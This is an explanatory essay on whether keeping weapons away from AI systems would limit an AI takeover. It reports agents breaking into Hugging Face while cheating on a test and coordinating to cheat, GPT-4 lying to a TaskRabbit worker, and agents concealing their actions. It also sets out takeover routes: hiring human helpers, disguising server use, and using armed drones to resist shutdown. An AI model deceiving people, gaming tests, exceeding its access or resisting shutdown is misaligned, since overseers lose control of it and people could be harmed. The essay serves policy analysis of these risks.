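AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, can already enter outside systems without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while cheating on a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions similar cases at Anthropic and dozens more documented by METR, an organization that tests AI models. None of the reported incidents involved weapons.

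The idea that an AI agent could get from a company's servers to a missile is conjecture. Armies keep many of their networks apart from the internet, require codes for important commands, and rely on people to carry out orders to fire. Outsiders can't easily judge how well these safeguards work, and it probably varies a lot. Designers of missile silos expect foreign intelligence services to try to get in, but a workshop making thousands of cheap drones in wartime may have little time for security.

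An AI system would not need to break into weapons that an army had already put under its control. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in Any Form of Weapon Control*, Cummings (2025) calls for a moratorium on using generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to control weapons until researchers can model and predict its hallucinations, the false outputs it presents as fact. Her concern is unreliability, so the moratorium could end just as the systems became capable enough to worry people who fear losing control of them. Aguirre points out in an essay on autonomous weapons that the danger shifts from incompetence in early versions to competence in later ones. A system that never mistakes a tractor for a tank is a better weapon for whoever controls it, even if that is the system itself.

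### Making a person arm the weapon by hand

*If you are worried about dangerous AI you should be in favour*, a blog post about remotely operated weapons, proposes blocking this route through the choice of weapons. The blogger considers remotely operated weapons as dangerous as autonomous ones, because an AI system that was good at hacking could take over either. But a human pilot would hopefully refuse to bomb his own seat of government, even if he received a plausible order to do it.

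The blogger's first choice is a treaty that bans both kinds of weapon. Failing that, the blogger thinks armies should keep only a few remotely operated weapons and have people arm them by hand, on orders sent through a chain of command that is as hard to hack as possible. The more destructive the weapon, the harder it should be to operate remotely, and nuclear weapons should never be under remote control.

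On a ground robot, manual arming could be as simple as a metal key that completes the firing circuit. A soldier turns the key before the robot leaves and removes it when the robot comes back. Suppose an army has 10,000 robots that carry weapons, and 300 are on a mission at any time. An intruder who took over the whole network could fire only the weapons on those 300. To use the rest, the intruder would have to send false orders to the soldiers who hold the keys, and some of them would probably call to check the orders first.

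An army loses much less by having people arm its robots manually with a key than by giving up the weapons. It can still send a robot with a machine gun down a street that soldiers can't safely enter. The rule works badly for weapons that have to stay ready, such as a robot that guards a trench for weeks, because somebody has to either leave the key in or run to the trench under fire. An inspector could check the key and the circuit without reading any code, so this rule would be easier to verify than the limits on autonomy under discussion in Geneva. But a mechanic could bypass the key after the inspector left.

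The blogger wanted governments to act while arsenals were small and armies had little money invested in them. For drones and ground robots, it seems too late for that, at least in Ukraine. A country fighting off an invasion is also unlikely to accept a rule that slows its weapons down.

### Who decides to launch nuclear weapons

Governments have already promised something similar for nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France said they would keep humans in control of decisions to use them, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle for the United States and China. Russia had made no comparable public pledge by then. The promises are political statements not backed by inspections, and a later government can drop them. The US Senate committee's draft defence bill would write part of the American promise into law.

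A human who controls the decision can still make a terrible one because of bad information. If an AI system produced a false warning of incoming missiles, a president might order a real launch. The 2022 statement also promised human involvement in the steps that inform a decision, but Biden and Xi's statement covers only the decision. Pfeifer thought there was little danger of an AI system tricking people into destroying themselves, except through a false alarm of this kind.

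Bad advice from an AI system could also be dangerous. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had AI models play out simulated nuclear crises. According to results Belshaw quotes in *It's so over*, the models never used any of the eight options for backing down in 21 games. When a model used tactical nuclear weapons, its opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time. The models may behave differently when they don't have a game to win. Still, a leader with full control of the missiles could get consistently aggressive advice from a model in a crisis.

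### Paying or persuading people

An AI system could also get a person to fetch a weapon or use one on its behalf. GPT-4 got a person's help with a much smaller task in a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023. It claimed to have poor eyesight and persuaded a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites. Researchers had set up the situation, and someone willing to solve a puzzle for a stranger would probably still refuse to commit murder.

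A moderator on LessWrong thought that killer robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI takeover, partly because an AI system could hire mercenaries. Pfeifer considered this very unlikely, since it would take many people willing to harm their own communities on a machine's orders. Someone else replied that people already do this when social media posts incite them to violence. But rioters are harder to direct than to incite, so an AI system that needed a particular building captured on a particular night would need more obedient helpers.

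Pfeifer also argued that the more human help an AI system needs, the more likely somebody is to notice and stop it. Suppose a plot needs 50 helpers, and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody does is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This supports Pfeifer's argument if the helpers understand what they are part of. But some might only rent out a warehouse or drive a van, without knowing what it is for. If each helper has a 0.5% chance of becoming suspicious enough to call the police, the chance that nobody does is about 78%. The plot's success therefore depends heavily on how long the AI system can keep its helpers ignorant, which is harder when they are handling weapons.

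Keeping weapons off robots does almost nothing to stop an AI system from hiring a gunman, because a person, not a robot, fires the gun. The main obstacles are the ones that human criminals face, such as police informers and identity checks at banks. Pfeifer wanted people to verify in person that they own their accounts. That would stop software from opening an account under an invented name, but not from paying a real person to open one.

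### Overpowering people without a body

Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI systems without bodies could defeat humanity even if none of them was much more intelligent than a person. He sets aside whether they would want to.

His argument depends on how many there would be. He assumes that around 2036 somebody develops an AI system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Training the system takes about 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ per second, figures that come from a report by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power used for training could run

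10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁸

copies for a year, or about 320 million. Karnofsky says "several hundred million", which he compares to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers to run more copies.

People could try to switch off the computers running the AI systems, but Karnofsky thinks the systems could prevent this by recruiting human allies to rent servers and buy property for them. Because a human would officially own the property, the authorities might find it hard to detect the systems' activity. The systems could also disguise their use of a company's servers as the company's own work. From such a base, they might take over other people's weapons or develop new ones, including biological weapons.

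*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether anyone could put so many new workers to use so quickly. It points out that a manager who suddenly received a million staff would have to write job descriptions and set up a hierarchy. New medicines and machines also need trials, manufacturing and regulatory approval, however fast somebody designs them. These delays would also slow down an AI system trying to build its own weapons.

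The number of copies also depends heavily on the assumptions. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ calculations would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. If training took a thousandth as many calculations and running each copy took as many as before, the formula would give about 320,000 copies, the workforce of a large company. According to the reply, a takeover is still plausible and wouldn't require hundreds of millions of copies.

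According to the reply, countries that saw a rival's AI as a threat to their existence would compete fiercely, and might use the first human-level AI systems to run fleets of attack drones rather than do commercial research. This is more troubling for a weapon restriction, because armies would be giving the systems weapons from the start.

*Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that Karnofsky assumes the AI systems can coordinate fluidly, and he does. The Hugging Face incident makes that assumption somewhat more believable, since Greenblatt reports that agents in separate test environments worked together for days on ways to cheat. But those agents all worked for one company on the same test. Systems from rival companies might find it harder to cooperate, particularly if people were using some of them to watch the others.

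An AI system with enough economic and political power might not need weapons. One LessWrong commenter imagined a system that ran companies, replaced their workers with robots, and gradually converted farmland to other uses until people ran out of food. No employee would have to believe they were working towards humanity's destruction. The commenter noted that NetDragon Websoft, a Chinese company, already had a chatbot as its chief executive. But heading one company is far from controlling a country's food supply, and the title doesn't show how much the chatbot decides.

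Pfeifer answered that wealth is useful only when somebody spends it, and that a government with enough weapons could destroy the machines that wealth had bought. If he is right, control of the government's own weapons matters a great deal. A state can seize an AI-run company's warehouses as long as its police and soldiers obey it. If it has replaced most of them with armed robots that run on the same AI system as the company, it may have no force willing to carry out the seizure. A weapon restriction could therefore help against an AI system that never fires a shot, by keeping the government able to enforce its laws.

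### A dilemma about AI systems that nobody can stop

Another commenter granted that Pfeifer's proposal might save lives, but called it "security theater" as protection against human extinction. The commenter argued that giving an AI system weapons never decides whether humanity survives. If the system misuses them, its operators will try to stop it. If they eventually succeed, humanity survives, so the system probably wasn't capable of killing everyone, even if it caused a terrible disaster. If they never succeed, the system is capable enough that it could have got weapons by itself.

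The second half of the argument doesn't follow, because the system's weapons might be the only reason its operators can't stop it. Suppose an AI system runs in a single remote data centre and has no way to stop an engineer from cutting the power. If it also controls the armed drones that guard the building, it may be able to use them to keep the engineer out. Karnofsky describes a larger version of this, in which AI systems that already operate many drones use them to defend territory.

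How much a weapons restriction helps depends on how many AI systems people could stop only if the systems started unarmed. Suppose 100 AI systems turn against their operators. People could stop 80 of them even if the systems were armed, could not stop 15 even if they started unarmed, and could stop the other five only if they started unarmed. A perfect restriction would then prevent five of the 20 catastrophes. The dilemma that a restriction is either unnecessary or ineffective holds only if no systems are like those five.

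Keeping weapons away from AI systems probably has some value even if they can resist shutdown, because that ability comes in degrees. *The Problem* quotes a danger threshold associated with Anthropic, under which an AI system must be "unambiguously capable of replicating, accumulating resources, and avoiding being shut down" indefinitely. A system might manage only one of these, or avoid shutdown for only a week. According to an online summary of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, agents inside four leading AI companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against people trying to shut them down. Weapons might make such a deployment much harder to shut down.

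A system that could eventually get weapons might need months to do it, and people might catch it in the meantime unless it hid what it was doing. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) classifies incidents partly by what an agent did to avoid detection, so concealment is not purely hypothetical.

Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that events won't by default happen slowly enough for humans to react easily. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but compares them to the signs before a civil war, in which rebels avoid hopeless battles and then join in quickly once they see a chance of winning. A few months' delay would help little against a system that waited for such a chance, though it might help a lot against a weaker one that tried too early.

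The commenter also conceded that weapons can determine whether an AI system causes serious harm short of extinction. Another commenter thought that humanity would survive even if an AI system launched every nuclear weapon in the world, but that billions of people might die. A policy that prevented such a launch would do enormous good, whether or not it reduced the risk of extinction.

The remaining part of the objection is that attention is limited, and work on weapons could take it away from making sure that AI doesn't kill everyone. This is a fair worry about the few researchers who could work on either problem. It applies less to diplomats and arms inspectors, most of whom wouldn't otherwise be doing alignment research.

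### Limiting what an AI system can do, or shaping what it wants

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two ways to make a very capable AI system safe. Capability control limits what the system can do, for example by cutting it off from the internet. Motivation selection shapes its goals so that it wouldn't use a dangerous ability even if it had one. Withholding weapons is a narrow form of capability control, because the system can still plan, earn money and persuade people.

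Bostrom thought that capability control was at best a temporary and auxiliary measure. Responding to Pfeifer's post, the LessWrong moderator similarly complained that banning weapons doesn't help to solve alignment and only makes one kind of misalignment less harmful. Both are right that a system with good aims would be safe on every route, including those that need no weapon. But an inspector can check a robot for a gun, while nobody has an equally dependable way to check an AI system's aims. If its developers got those aims wrong without noticing, people would have to rely on whatever limits there were on its capabilities.

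Other limits may deserve priority over limits on weapons. The moderator suggested improving computer security, or controlling the laboratories that an AI system could hire to develop new pathogens. Better security would protect the networks that command drones and the bank accounts that an AI system might rob to pay its helpers. Pfeifer agreed that limits on new microorganisms would be a very good step. But he thought weapons were more urgent, because very few people are both able and willing to help cause human extinction, while armies are quickly building weapons that need less human help. The war in Ukraine supports his point about weapons, but his point about helpers is weaker because an AI system that was good at biology could supply much of the skill itself.
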